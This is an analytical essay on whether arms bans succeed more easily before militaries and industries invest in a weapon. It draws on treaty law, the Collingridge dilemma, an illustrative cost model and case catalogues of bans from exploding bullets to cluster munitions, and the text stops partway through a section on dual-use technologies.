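# Are Weapons Easier to Ban Before Militaries and Industries Invest in Them?

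## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

A weapons ban is an agreement between states that forbids using, making, holding or deploying a kind of weapon. An agreement that only caps how many a state may own is a limit. Governments have agreed to ban exploding bullets, poison gas, biological weapons, blinding lasers, antipersonnel landmines and cluster munitions, among others. Some of these bans came before any army had the weapon in quantity, others came after decades of use, and their results have varied widely. Many people who work on arms control believe that timing explains part of this variation, and that a weapon is easiest to ban before it has users, budgets, factories and a place in war plans.

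*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) argues that a pre-emptive ban, which states adopt before armed forces have widely fielded or used a weapon, is in some ways easier to agree on because no government has to give up a weapon its forces have already integrated. No state's security depends on the weapon yet, and no office inside a defence ministry has a reason to fight for it. A late ban, which states adopt after their forces have bought the weapon in quantity and used it, has to overcome both obstacles.

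Writing about artificial intelligence, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argued in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* for seeking restraint before a technology arrives in forms that are already military or hard to restrict. They warned that the room for restraint narrows considerably once companies have released a capability or nuclear planners have adopted it.

Scharre and Lamberth also make a counterpoint that is at least as important. Nobody knows how useful a new weapon will be. One government may want to ban the whole line of development because it fears an arms race, while another may refuse to give up something that could win wars. Nobody knows how horrible the weapon will be either. The full horror of poison gas and nuclear weapons became clear only when they were used, so a campaign for an early ban has no photographs or casualty lists to show people. Acting early avoids resistance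 from militaries and industries that have already invested in a weapon, but it may add resistance from governments that don't want to give up its potential, and logic alone can't settle which is greater.

### What builds up around a weapon

Investment here means the money, factories, jobs, trained units and war plans that people have committed to a weapon. It builds up in stages, so no single date separates "before investment" from after. A weapon is entrenched when so much depends on it that removing it would cause large losses. The table shows a typical sequence.

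| Stage | What a state has newly committed | Who now has something to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | A few people's time | Almost nobody |
| Research | Laboratory budgets, specialists' careers | Scientists and the agencies that fund them |
| Testing | Prototypes, test ranges, a programme office | The officers and officials who run the programme |
| Production | Factories, contracts, supply chains | Manufacturers, their workers, legislators with a plant in the district |
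| Fielding | Stockpiles, trained units, doctrine (official teaching on how the force will fight) | A whole armed service, and allies who rely on it |
| Use in war | Battle plans and a combat record | Commanders who can point to fights the weapon won |

Different agreements apply at different points in this sequence. According to Scharre and Lamberth, non-proliferation agreements try to keep states from getting the underlying technology, bans typically allow the technology but forbid developing, producing or stockpiling the weapon, limitation treaties allow production up to a set number, and rules of war restrict use. So one person can call a ban "early" because it arrives while the weapon is still a sketch, and another because it arrives just before production starts.

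Private firms may also build the factories for a dual-use technology, one with both civilian and military uses, before any military asks for it. Shaw and colleagues made this point about AI, whose most consequential capabilities are emerging from private laboratories and startups. A ban adopted before militaries invest in such a technology may therefore still come after industry has invested.

States also adopt weapons at different speeds. One country may be training units with a weapon that its neighbours have only read about. How much this matters depends on the rules for making the treaty.

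### How states make treaties, and leave them

The general rules for making treaties are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). Formally, it covers only treaties that states concluded after it came into force for them, in 1980 at the earliest, though much of it restates older customary law. Negotiators begin by adopting a text. By default, every state taking part must agree to it. At an international conference, two-thirds of the states present and voting must agree, unless the same majority picks another rule.

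After a treaty is adopted, a state becomes a party only by a further act, commonly by signing and then ratifying it (formally confirming its consent, often after a vote in parliament). Until it ratifies, a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless it has made clear that it does not intend to join. The treaty comes into force on the terms written into it, often after a set number of ratifications. A state that does not join is not bound by the treaty's rules unless they later bind it as customary international law.

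A party can withdraw from a treaty on the terms the treaty sets, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the treaty has no exit clause, a party can withdraw only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must give at least twelve months' notice.

These exit rules matter to governments worried about giving up a weapon of unknown value. A government might renounce a weapon that exists only on paper and learn twenty years later that it would have been extremely useful. The convention lets a party leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if nobody foresaw the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of its consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations it still has to perform. Regret over giving up a weapon would probably not meet these conditions. A cautious government asked to sign early will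 therefore care a good deal about the exit clause, and a ban with an easy exit may attract more signatures but offer less protection.

Some forums decide by consensus instead of voting. One is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons. Any of its 128 parties can block an agreement (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). In November 2026 the parties failed to open treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons (weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action) after Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report (Løvold, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026).

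Consensus rules make the timing claim more demanding. If every state has a veto, one heavily invested state can block the text, so average investment across the world hardly matters. A ban then has to come before *any* determined participant has become attached to the weapon. Supporters can escape the veto by moving to a conference that votes, but the attached states then stay away.

### Four meanings of success

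Whether early bans do better depends on what "better" means, and writers on the subject slide between at least four answers:

1. States adopt the ban.
2. The states that have the weapon join it.
3. Behaviour changes: states build, keep or use less of the weapon than they otherwise would.
4. The ban survives a crisis, when some party has a strong reason to break it or leave.

Landmines show how much the verdict on a ban can shift. States adopted a treaty against antipersonnel mines in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) linked new use and production to at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the highest annual total since 2020. Some European states have withdrawn from the treaty, which the demining charity MAG noted with concern in *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026).

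Scharre and Lamberth chose the third meaning. They counted arms control as successful if it restrains what states do, even without a treaty, and as a failure if it restrains nobody, however many states have signed. They found that an agreement's legal status seems to make little or no difference to whether states keep it. On the second meaning, they quoted the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who holds that a ban is hard to call successful if the vast majority of states ratify it but the states that produce or use the weapon do not.

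The choice of meaning affects early and late bans differently. With a late ban, everybody knows which states have the weapon, and observers can count the stockpiles as they shrink. An early ban may have no owners to recruit, so the second test should be whether the states *able to build* the weapon have joined. The third test is even harder to apply to an early ban, because nobody fields the weapon before or after it, whether the treaty held states back or they never wanted the weapon. An early ban can also be widely adopted simply because the signatories gave up nothing they wanted. A crisis provides better evidence, because only then does some party badly want what it gave up, but many early bans have never faced one.

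### Timing or usefulness?

The main rival to the timing explanation is low military utility, where utility means how much people believe a weapon helps an armed force achieve its aims. On this account, armed forces spend money on weapons they expect to work, so a weapon that has attracted little investment is often one that generals have considered and rejected. Governments readily give up such weapons. Early bans would therefore look easy even if timing had no effect, because low utility would have caused both the lack of investment and the willingness to sign.

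Scharre and Lamberth called military value the most important influence on whether states want arms control, and accepted that most successful bans cover weapons that are not especially effective. States have largely kept chemical weapons off the battlefield but have not given up their nuclear weapons, even though nuclear weapons cause more suffering. Scharre and Lamberth attribute this to the decisive advantage that nuclear weapons give.

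They also thought it too simple to say that only useless weapons get banned. Gas has some value even when it kills nobody, because the threat of it forces enemy troops to wear masks that make it harder to see, breathe and shoot accurately. Most states forgo that advantage because they dislike the suffering gas causes and expect retaliation in kind. The legal scholar Sean Watts, whose work Scharre and Lamberth summarised, treats effectiveness and deployment as separate factors. He finds that effective weapons and widely deployed weapons both resist regulation, while new weapons have a mixed record, which is evidence against the view that acting early is enough.

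Two unusual kinds of case can help separate the effect of timing from that of a weapon's uselessness. The first is a weapon that armed forces badly wanted before anyone had built it in quantity. If states banned such weapons and the bans held, then timing, or something else besides uselessness, contributed. The second is a weapon that armed forces had bought in bulk and come to regard as nearly worthless. If governments dropped it without much trouble, factories and trained units are weaker obstacles than the timing claim implies. If the programme continued for years after the generals lost interest, entrenchment is real. Most weapons fit neither description, so long lists of bans provide limited evidence for choosing between the explanations.

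Even the unusual cases do not perfectly separate the effects of investment and utility, because investment changes utility. An army that has trained with a weapon for ten years and rewritten its doctrine around it will get more out of it than an army that has just received it. The people who run the programme also tell ministers how useful the weapon is. Some of a weapon's apparent high military value late in its life therefore comes from the money already spent, and that part should strictly be attributed to entrenchment.

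### The cases that go missing

The weapons and bans that historians know about are also not a fair sample, because people remember dangerous new weapons and dramatic failures of arms control more readily than weapons that nobody built. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas collected dozens of technologies that governments or inventors delayed, abandoned or never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on "death dust", a radiological weapon. Of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most ended without a bomb. Maas suspected that even his list is incomplete, since an idea that officials dropped early may have left no public record.

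Maas also described how people misread the footnotes. They see that a state passed up a powerful technology and conclude that it never could have worked, and that the state would have raced for it otherwise. Sometimes that is correct. In other cases the cause was bureaucratic infighting or political instability, and in a few it was apparently real concern about risk or treaty commitments. This matters for the low-utility explanation, which is very easy to apply after the fact. A weapon without a combat record always looks less useful than one with a long record, so the judgement of usefulness has to come from what officers and officials believed *before* the ban. (Many of Maas's cases involved no treaty, so they are evidence that restraint happens and only indirectly evidence about bans.)

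Failed proposals are also often left out, which biases the comparison the other way, in favor of early bans. People are more likely to remember a ban that collapsed in wartime than an early proposal that a few delegations turned down before anyone had drafted a text. The claim that early bans are easier is about the rate of success, so testing it requires counting the failures as well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments had proposed twenty early bans and adopted four, and had proposed eight late bans and adopted four. A list of treaties would show four of each, even though half of the late proposals had succeeded and only a fifth of the early ones.

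Real early agreements are rare. Canfil (2019) observes in *Controlling Tomorrow* that arms control mostly concerns technologies that at least one side already has, and argues that early control appeals only to unusually far-sighted states with reason to think their lead will be short. If so, governments that sign early differ from the rest before negotiations begin, and their good record may be partly due to those differences.

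Theory can explain why timing might matter, and comparisons across many treaties can show whether early bans last more often. Neither can establish why a particular government acted as it did. Histories of single weapons can, especially where votes, archives and lobbying records show who resisted and what they stood to lose, but a handful of histories cannot show how common the pattern is.

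## Theory: why control gets harder as knowledge improves

The best-known theory of why timing matters is the Collingridge dilemma, which comes from the study of civilian technology. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set it out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), drawing mostly on nuclear power, pollution and the history of the car. People can change a technology early on, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Collingridge wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

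*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how they built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the effects on social life. Today everybody can see these effects, but cars are very hard to change.

Collingridge thought that people make early decisions in ignorance and will get many of them wrong, so what matters most is how easily they can correct their mistakes. The bioethicist Wendell Wallach instead concludes that governments should act early. He prefers "upstream" management to rules that arrive once a technology is entrenched or something has gone badly wrong. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes Wallach in order to disagree with him.

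### How a technology becomes entrenched

Collingridge argues that technologies become entrenched because they come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many others. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (Liebert and Schmidt, 2010) compares an entrenched technology to a train on a track.

Collingridge also thought some technologies are harder to correct than others from the start. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) lists his warning signs: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Nuclear submarines have all four and landmines have almost none, so if Collingridge was right, a state could find it physically easier to give up millions of mines than a dozen submarines.

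For weapons, at least five things make removal harder, and they don't all work in the same way.

A weapon needs supporting infrastructure, such as depots, test ranges, spare parts and other equipment that fits it. If a navy has designed its ships around one missile, banning the missile means paying to rebuild the ships, even if nobody lobbies against the ban.

**Jobs and careers.** Engineers and officers spend years becoming expert in a particular weapon. Collingridge thought that experts tend to be too optimistic about the technology they work on, and that they serve the large organisations that commission their advice. He called the result dogmatism and, as Genus and Stirling explain, expected it to flourish where outside scrutiny is weak. Military secrecy keeps scrutiny weak. (How hard armed services and manufacturers actually fight a ban is a question for voting and lobbying records.)

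**Concentrated gains and diffuse harms.** *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article mainly about environmental and safety risks, observes that an innovation's benefits tend to be immediate and go to identifiable people, while its harms tend to be delayed and spread across everybody. Weapons are an extreme case. A contractor knows what a contract is worth, but the people the weapon will injure don't yet know they will be injured, and many live in another country and can't vote against the government that bought it.

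**Doctrine.** If an army plans to hold a long border with mines and few soldiers, giving up the mines means finding more soldiers or a new plan. Allies may have based their own plans on the original one. Collingridge noticed a related effect: competition, including between states, leads rivals to work on perfecting the same technology and stop looking for alternatives.

**The fear of being the only side to give up a weapon**, unlike the other four, can exist before anyone has spent anything. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) models two states racing to deploy a technology that endangers both, and examines how their relative knowledge, their enmity and the trade-off between safety and performance affect their willingness to cut corners to win. A state that holds back alone may give its rival the lead. Acting early does not by itself remove this fear, but investment can make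 it worse, because a rival that has built the weapon keeps the know-how after destroying its stock and could rearm quickly.

Collingridge described another trap, the "hedging circle", using electricity supply as his example. Planners expect demand to grow and build large power stations just in case. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, demand rises, and the forecast appears to have been right. Arms races can work the same way. One state buys a weapon in case its rival does, the rival buys it in response, and the first state's planners conclude that they were right.

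### Money already spent

Past spending is still not a good reason to keep a weapon. Suppose a ministry has spent 5 billion on a missile, needs another 1 billion to finish it, and would end up with a missile worth 0.8 billion. It should stop, because the remaining cost exceeds the benefit and the 5 billion can't be recovered whether or not it finishes the missile.

A rational planner should still count what the money bought, because it affects what the state can do in the future. If the 5 billion paid for a factory that can now make missiles cheaply, the state loses more by accepting a ban than it would have lost before building the factory.

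The spending also created people who will resist cancellation. Workers at the factory need the next order, and the officials who approved the programme would have to explain to a parliamentary committee why the state was scrapping it. Resisting can be sensible for each of them even when the state as a whole would gain from stopping. According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge advised preferring options with low fixed costs when nobody knows how expensive a mistake will be to correct, because less money is lost if the choice turns out to be wrong.

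### A worked example

A simple formula shows how these pieces fit together. The numbers are invented and only illustrate the reasoning. For one state:

net value of a ban = value of the rival's restraint − value of its own weapon − cost of dismantling

| Situation | Rival's restraint | Own weapon | Dismantling | Net value of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has invested | 10 | 8 | 0 | +2 |
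| This state has invested | 10 | 11 | 2 | −3 |
| Both states have invested | 13 | 11 | 2 | 0 |

Before investment, the state would gain a little from a ban. Investment makes the weapon more useful to the state and leaves it with stocks that it would have to destroy under a ban. These two changes turn the small gain into a loss, even though the table excludes money already spent.

The last row does not fit the timing claim well. If the rival invests too, its weapon becomes more dangerous, so its restraint is worth more, which partly offsets the harm that investment does to the prospects of a ban. Investment therefore hurts those prospects most when one side has invested much more than the other, when dismantling is expensive, or when political pressure leads a government to misjudge its gains and losses. For example, if the government listens mainly to its own generals and manufacturers and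 counts their losses at one and a half times their real size, the last row becomes 13 − 19.5, or −6.5.

An early ban can also fail even if no factories exist. If the state thinks its rival is only 70% likely to comply, the rival's restraint in the first row is worth 7 instead of 10, and the net value drops to −1. Better verification, meaning better ways for the parties to check on each other, could make this ban viable, but moving faster could not.

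Suppose the state doesn't know whether the weapon will turn out devastating or feeble. If it is devastating, the rival's restraint is worth 16 and the state's own weapon 10, so a ban is worth +6. If it is feeble, the figures are 4 and 6, and a ban is worth −2. With even odds the average is +2, as in the first row, and the state should sign. But a government that puts the chance of devastation at only 20% values the ban at −0.4 and refuses, which is enough to block it under consensus rules. Nobody can prove that government's estimate wrong, because the weapon doesn't exist yet.

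Even the government that expects to gain from signing may prefer to wait and see how well the weapon works. If the weapon proves feeble, the government can decline to sign and lose nothing. If it proves devastating, the government can still agree to a late ban, worth 6 minus however much entrenchment has reduced its value. In the table, the state's own investment lowered the value of a ban by 5, so a late ban would be worth 1. With an even chance of needing that ban, waiting is worth 0.5, much less than the 2 from signing now. But if both sides invest and the value of a ban falls by only 2, waiting is also worth 2. If entrenchment lowers the value by less than that, waiting is better.

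So "it's too early" can be a sound argument, provided the government is right that changing course later will be cheap. (This arithmetic is generous to waiting. It leaves out anyone the weapon kills while governments are learning about it, and it assumes the rival will still agree to a ban later.)

### Collingridge's remedy

Collingridge proposed, in effect, to keep that later cost small by choosing technologies and policies whose mistakes people could discover quickly and correct cheaply. He called such decisions corrigible, and treated making them as equivalent to choosing systems that are easy to control and to keeping options open. In practice this favours small units over huge ones, several competing technologies over one, and step-by-step commitments. He also wanted people to keep scrutinising a technology after it had become entrenched, so missing the early period was no reason to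 give up.

A defence ministry following this advice would test prototypes before paying for a production line, design ships that could carry more than one kind of missile, and avoid making a whole service dependent on one weapon. It could take these steps without knowing whether a ban will be needed, and it would lose less if a weapon were later banned.

A ban is also a decision made under ignorance, so the same test applies to it. Governments could, for example, adopt a ten-year moratorium with a review at the end. It is normally easier to lift a ban on a weapon that nobody has built than to withdraw a weapon that armies rely on, which is a reason to risk banning too soon rather than too late. This reason is weaker if a rival might cheat during the moratorium, because a state that complied would need years to rebuild its research teams.

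Croy argued that Collingridge had undermined his own remedy. Keeping a technology correctable costs money, and nobody can tell how much to spend in the early days, when the choice matters most. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could have worked out the cost of monitoring it either. Croy added that a less flexible approach may be equally reasonable or better when time is short, and a government that thinks it is in an arms race will certainly say that time is short. Liebert and Schmidt worried instead that if people took Collingridge's criteria seriously, they might stop developing new technologies at all.

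In the worked example, Croy's objection means that the government can't know in advance how much entrenchment will cost, so it can't know whether waiting is safe. This is a problem for Collingridge, but it's equally a problem for anyone who says waiting is harmless. Croy's own answer was that consequences can be more or less predictable. For example, people in 1990 could forecast the consequences of the electric car much better than people in 1908 could forecast those of the petrol car. Croy therefore recommended a more modest rule, that at least some of the options under development should be easy to correct.

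### The prematurity objection

The prematurity objection holds that states cannot sensibly ban a capability before it exists and its effects are known. This objection uses the information half of the dilemma as a reason to wait.

The objection is much stronger for cars than for weapons. Nobody designed the car to pollute the air, but people who design a weapon intend it to do harm and usually know what kind. Liebert and Schmidt argue more generally that purposes now drive even much basic research, so people can debate those purposes at the start, before anyone can predict the consequences. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that new technologies often bring familiar risks, noting that "even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table". Most of the successes it describes in controlling pollution and other hazards involved dangers that scientists already understood.

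This suggests banning an intended effect instead of a technical design. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers, for example, covers laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. Such a rule doesn't have to describe hardware that no one has invented yet, and engineers can't escape it by changing the hardware.

It works less well when the effect isn't what people object to. An autonomous weapon may kill with an ordinary bullet, and the objection is to how it chose the target. Intentions are also hard to inspect, since a laser built to measure distance may also be able to damage eyes. And whatever its effect on the victim, a weapon may make a crisis more likely to turn into war, or start an arms race. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that risks are especially hard to manage when they depend on how people and governments respond to an innovation, or when the technology is a broad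 and loosely defined capability. In those cases, the objection that a ban would be premature still largely holds.

Another reply is to gather the missing information. In the late 1990s Germany's Office of Technology Assessment and several German peace research institutes developed an approach called preventive arms control, which examines weapons while they are still at the research stage. As Kumst describes it in *The Case for Preventive Arms Control*, technologically advanced states would set up boards of scientists from different disciplines to follow civilian and military research. The boards would identify possible weapon technologies, estimate how soon each might be ready and how likely it was to succeed, and assess its likely effects on the prevention of war, the damage war does, costs, sustainable development and humanitarian security. Political leaders would weigh these findings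 against the armed forces' legitimate interest in better equipment.

This would let leaders decide before a nearly finished product put pressure on them. But each country would be assessing its own research, and its rivals would have little reason to trust a favourable verdict. The board may also miss some facts, since, as Demos Helsinki's *What is the Collingridge dilemma* notes, sometimes only people closely involved in developing an early technology know its possible consequences. Even a perfect assessment would not remove the fear of being the only country to hold back. It could make that fear worse, because a board that reports that a weapon will be devastating also tells its government what a rival might gain by building it first.

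### Are early technologies really easy to steer?

Critics have also attacked the other half of Collingridge's dilemma, the assumption that control is easy at the start. Liebert and Schmidt point out that he was vague about what "early" and "late" mean, and that he assumed science is much easier to control than the market. This is doubtful for weapons, because a government can at least see products on the market but may not know that a rival's laboratory exists. Genus and Stirling report a similar complaint, that attempts to involve the public early in decisions on new technology often miss the important commitments, which are made elsewhere and even earlier.

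The harm from leaded petrol was foreseeable while the technology was young, but the United States still settled on it as its main fuel in 1925. The European Environment Agency's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* recounts how Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, told a conference that lead was as serious a threat to public health as infectious disease, and predicted that the poisoning would develop gradually. He was right, but his warning did not change the choice of fuel. In the 1930s, according to Genus and Stirling, the findings of the leading scientific authority on lead led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure.

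Late control is often possible, however. Pearson (2016), in a presentation on energy systems, argued that governments and firms can break lock-in, though it usually takes deliberate action. *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives the example of rich countries, which put millions of polluting cars on the road and cleaned them up afterwards. The article counts this as a success only if nature can recover in the meantime. Controlling a weapon late cannot undo the deaths it has already caused.

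According to *Can We Still Regulate Emerging Technologies?* (Kühn, 2019), governments needed almost a quarter of a century to agree on global rules against the spread of nuclear weapons, and almost fifty years from the first long-range rocket launches to set up controls on missile technology. Kühn attributes today's difficulties more to politics than to the speed of technology. The rules in both examples were mainly meant to stop more states from getting the weapons, and states that already had them were able to keep them, much as the theory of entrenchment would predict.

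## Comparisons across many weapons and treaties

If investment makes weapons harder to ban, early bans should have a better record than late ones. Several scholars have studied long lists of weapons and treaties to find out why some restrictions work, and those lists offer a rough test of this prediction.

Scharre and Lamberth catalogued 44 attempts at arms control, from ancient Hindu rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. For each attempt they recorded the weapon, the year, the kind of restriction, the motive and a brief verdict, such as "successful", "short lived" or "failed". They included some attempts that never produced a treaty. For instance, they counted Germany's withdrawal of a saw-backed bayonet in the First World War as a success. Germany withdrew it after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing soldiers they found with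 it.

### Which features of a weapon matter

The legal scholars Watts and Crootof, whose work Scharre and Lamberth built on, studied similar histories to learn what makes states willing to restrict a weapon. Neither scored or counted cases, so their factors are expert generalisations, not statistical results.

Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, reviewed thirteen kinds of weapon and drew out six factors.

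| Factor | What Watts found |
|---|---|
| Effectiveness | States rarely give up a weapon that reaches otherwise unreachable enemies or that can win a war |
| Novelty | States have accepted early limits on some new weapons and resisted them on others |
| Deployment | Weapons that armed forces have widely fielded resist bans |
| Medical compatibility | Weapons resist restriction if field hospitals can treat the wounds they cause |
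| Disruptiveness | Weapons that upset the balance of power nearly always reach the battlefield |
| Notoriety | Public disgust makes restriction easier, and campaigners can build it up |

Watts thought effectiveness might be the most important of the six factors. Novelty and deployment both bear on whether weapons are easier to ban early, and the record on deployment supports that claim better. States accepted early limits on some new kinds of weapon, including air bombardment, gas and biological weapons, but resisted early limits on nuclear weapons, submarines and blinding lasers. Watts found undeployed weapons "somewhat tolerant" of restriction. Widely deployed weapons were resistant to bans for long periods, though they were "by no means prohibition proof".

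Watts also warned that the link between non-deployment and easy bans is tenuous. States are unlikely to develop or buy a weapon that obviously violates the laws of war. Revulsion at a weapon could therefore keep it out of arsenals and make it easy to ban, even if timing and military usefulness had no effect.

Crootof (2015) started from the bans that people commonly cite when they argue about autonomous weapons, including those on crossbows, submarines, landmines and blinding lasers. She called a ban successful if states enacted it and it limited use of the weapon. She found eight traits that seem to help:

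- the weapon causes unnecessary suffering
- nobody can aim it properly or control its effects
- it is not very effective
- other weapons can do the same job
- the ban is clear and narrow
- earlier rules already cover the weapon
- the public cares
- enough states, and the right ones, support the ban

Timing is not among the eight traits, but it is related to effectiveness. Crootof observed that once a weapon has proved useful, it is difficult to persuade states to stop using it. On this view, an early ban is easier because nobody has yet shown that the weapon works, so timing and low utility are partly the same explanation. But uncertainty about effectiveness can also make a ban harder. In *Autonomous weapons*, Watts (2016) applied his factors to that technology and identified this uncertainty as a main reason to expect states to resist.

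Scharre and Lamberth wrote that Watts and Crootof both treat effectiveness as arguably the most important factor. This describes Watts's view fairly, but Crootof stated that she does not discuss how much weight each factor on her list carries. She did find that most failed bans covered weapons that were extremely effective and could do what nothing else could at the time. Like Scharre and Lamberth, she treated chemical weapons as an exception.

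According to Watts, states will sometimes accept rules on how they use a widely deployed weapon when they won't accept a ban. But Scharre and Lamberth found that complete bans hold better than rules on use, and called the record of the 1980 rules on landmines and incendiary weapons "a miserable failure". These findings can both be correct, because Watts studied what states agree to, while Scharre and Lamberth studied whether they comply. If so, people who campaign after a weapon is widely deployed have an extra problem, since the treaty they can get is the kind that armies are more likely to break.

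### Sorting the bans by stage

Scharre and Lamberth did not record how far a weapon had spread when states tried to ban it, but their case histories make it possible to sort the attempts roughly. The table's nineteen entries start in 1868 and cover only attempts to forbid using, making, holding or deploying a kind of weapon. The table leaves out limits on numbers, rules about targets, export controls and restraint without an agreement. It also leaves out the 1899 ban on poison, which armies had known for thousands of years but did not depend on.

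| Stage | Ban | Verdict in the catalogue | Why the coding is doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Explosive bullets, 1868 | Kept in spirit, overtaken by technology | Armies routinely use small exploding rounds against equipment, which the text forbids |
| Early | Expanding bullets, 1899 | Successful in war | British troops had already used them in colonial campaigns |
| Early | Gas-filled shells, 1899 | Failed | Germany's first big gas attack used canisters, which the text did not cover |
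| Early | Explosives dropped from balloons, 1899 and 1907 | Short lived | States wrote the 1899 ban to last only five years |
| Early | Five bans on weapons in particular places: Antarctica, outer space, the moon, the seabed, nuclear-free zones | Successful (all five) | The nuclear weapons concerned were already in mass production |
| Early | Environmental weapons, 1977 | Successful | The United States had already tried rainmaking in war |
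| Early | Fragments that X-rays cannot detect, 1980 | Successful | Few doubts |
| Early | Blinding lasers, 1995 | Successful | Several armies had laser programmes |
| Late | Submarines, 1899 and 1921–22 | Failed, never ratified | The 1899 attempt was early |
| Late | Gas and bacteriological weapons, 1925 | Largely successful in the Second World War | Armies had used gas heavily, but few had bacteriological weapons |
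| Late | Biological weapons, 1972 | Generally successful | The Soviet Union secretly built a new programme |
| Late | Intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | Successful in the Cold War, then collapsed | It lasted about thirty years |
| Late | Chemical weapons, 1993 | Generally successful | Syria used them after joining |
| Late | Landmines, 1997 | Generally successful | The United States, Russia and China stayed out |
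| Late | Cluster munitions, 2008 | Generally successful | Several non-members have used them since |

If the missile treaty counts as a success, early bans succeeded about as often as late ones, in 10 of 12 cases (83%) compared with 6 of 7 (86%).

The comparison depends heavily on the doubtful codings, though, and reasonable choices about them lead to opposite results. If a ban fails when the main owners stay out or when it eventually collapses, the bans on landmines, cluster munitions and intermediate-range missiles count as failures. Late bans then succeeded in only 3 of 7 cases (43%), well behind early ones. But the five bans on places are arguably not early, because they restricted where states could put a weapon that some of them already had in large numbers. Without those five, and with the 1899 submarine proposal added as an early failure, early bans succeeded in 5 of 8 cases (63%),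 a lower rate than late bans had under the original coding.

Even the result most favourable to early bans, a success rate of 83% against 43% for the others, is weak evidence. Randomly assigning the 13 successes and 6 failures to the 19 bans would put early bans at least that far ahead about 9% of the time.

### Does low usefulness do better?

The same nineteen bans can be sorted by how useful people thought each weapon was when states tried to ban it. Scharre and Lamberth described the military value of putting weapons on the moon or in Antarctica as low and saw no military benefit in undetectable fragments, but they thought environmental weapons and blinding lasers would undoubtedly have value. Watts judged that chemical and biological weapons had never offered enough advantage to count as effective. The usefulness ratings for the other weapons are rougher.

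| | Thought to be of little use | Thought useful or promising |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 7 of 9 succeeded | 3 of 3 succeeded |
| Late | 3 of 3 succeeded | 3 of 4 succeeded |

Bans on weapons of little use succeeded in 10 of 12 cases and bans on useful weapons in 6 of 7. By coincidence, early bans also succeeded in 10 of 12 cases and late bans in 6 of 7, so usefulness explains which bans succeeded no better than timing does.

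The result depends on two entries, gas shells and balloons. In 1899 nobody had developed the shells, and a scholar writing in 1928, whom Crootof quotes, called free balloons "perfectly useless". During the First World War armies came to see gas and bombing from the air as possible ways to break the stalemate or terrorise the enemy. If both entries are coded as "useful" based on what armies thought by 1915, bans on weapons of little use succeeded in 10 of 10 cases and bans on useful weapons in only 6 of 9. Low utility then looks like a strong explanation of a ban's success, but only because the coding uses information that the delegates of 1899 did not have.

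Neither explanation easily accounts for this. The two early bans that failed covered weapons whose value changed after the ban, which is the risk a cautious government worries about when asked to sign early.

The three useful weapons that states banned early were expanding bullets, environmental weapons and blinding lasers. Scharre and Lamberth attributed the success of the last two bans partly to their narrow scope, so these cases are weaker evidence for acting early than they appear. Governments gave up less than the names of the treaties suggest. Armies could still use lasers to dazzle an enemy, for example.

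### How long the bans took

Timing better explains how long a ban takes. Russia adapted its exploding bullet for use against people in 1867, and states banned such bullets the next year. The United States renounced environmental warfare in 1972, and a treaty followed five years later. But Watts traced the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions to a push in the late 1960s and early 1970s, so each took decades to produce a ban. Gas took even longer. States banned its use in 1925, after a war in which all sides had used it, and agreed to destroy their stocks only in 1993.

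These comparisons depend on when each effort to ban a weapon is considered to have begun. The organised campaign against landmines began around 1991 and won its treaty in six years, about as long as the environmental treaty took. Watts also counted blinding lasers among the weapons that states were slow to regulate, even though they were banned before anyone had used them in combat. The comparisons also leave out early proposals that failed. Still, campaigners against landmines and cluster munitions needed a long time to change minds, and the states that had invested most heavily in those weapons never joined the treaties.

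### When a weapon looks like a civilian product

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compared technologies instead of treaties. They aimed to include every technology that states had used as a weapon, or to carry weapons, since the industrial revolution began around 1760. They drew candidates from existing lists, such as those of military revolutions and of technologies that the US government considers critical, and checked them against the full texts of arms control agreements from 1816 to 2010. This gave them 24 technologies, from artillery and torpedoes to drones and cyber weapons.

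Vaynman and Volpe left out components and general technologies such as semiconductors, engines and electricity. Most of these would have fitted their theory very well, because they are everywhere, their military and civilian versions look alike, and no treaty limits them. But they thought states had little reason to want limits on electricity, so counting it as a failure of arms control would have made the theory seem better supported than it is.

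They then rated each technology as high or low on distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether factories make the military version differently, how armed forces deploy it, and how quickly somebody could convert a civilian version to military use. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

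The two scales create different problems for a treaty. If military and civilian versions look alike, the parties need close inspections to catch cheating. Those inspections reveal a lot that the treaty doesn't cover if the technology is widespread. For example, an inspector who visits a shipyard to count battleships also sees the other ships. Combining the two scales gives four zones.

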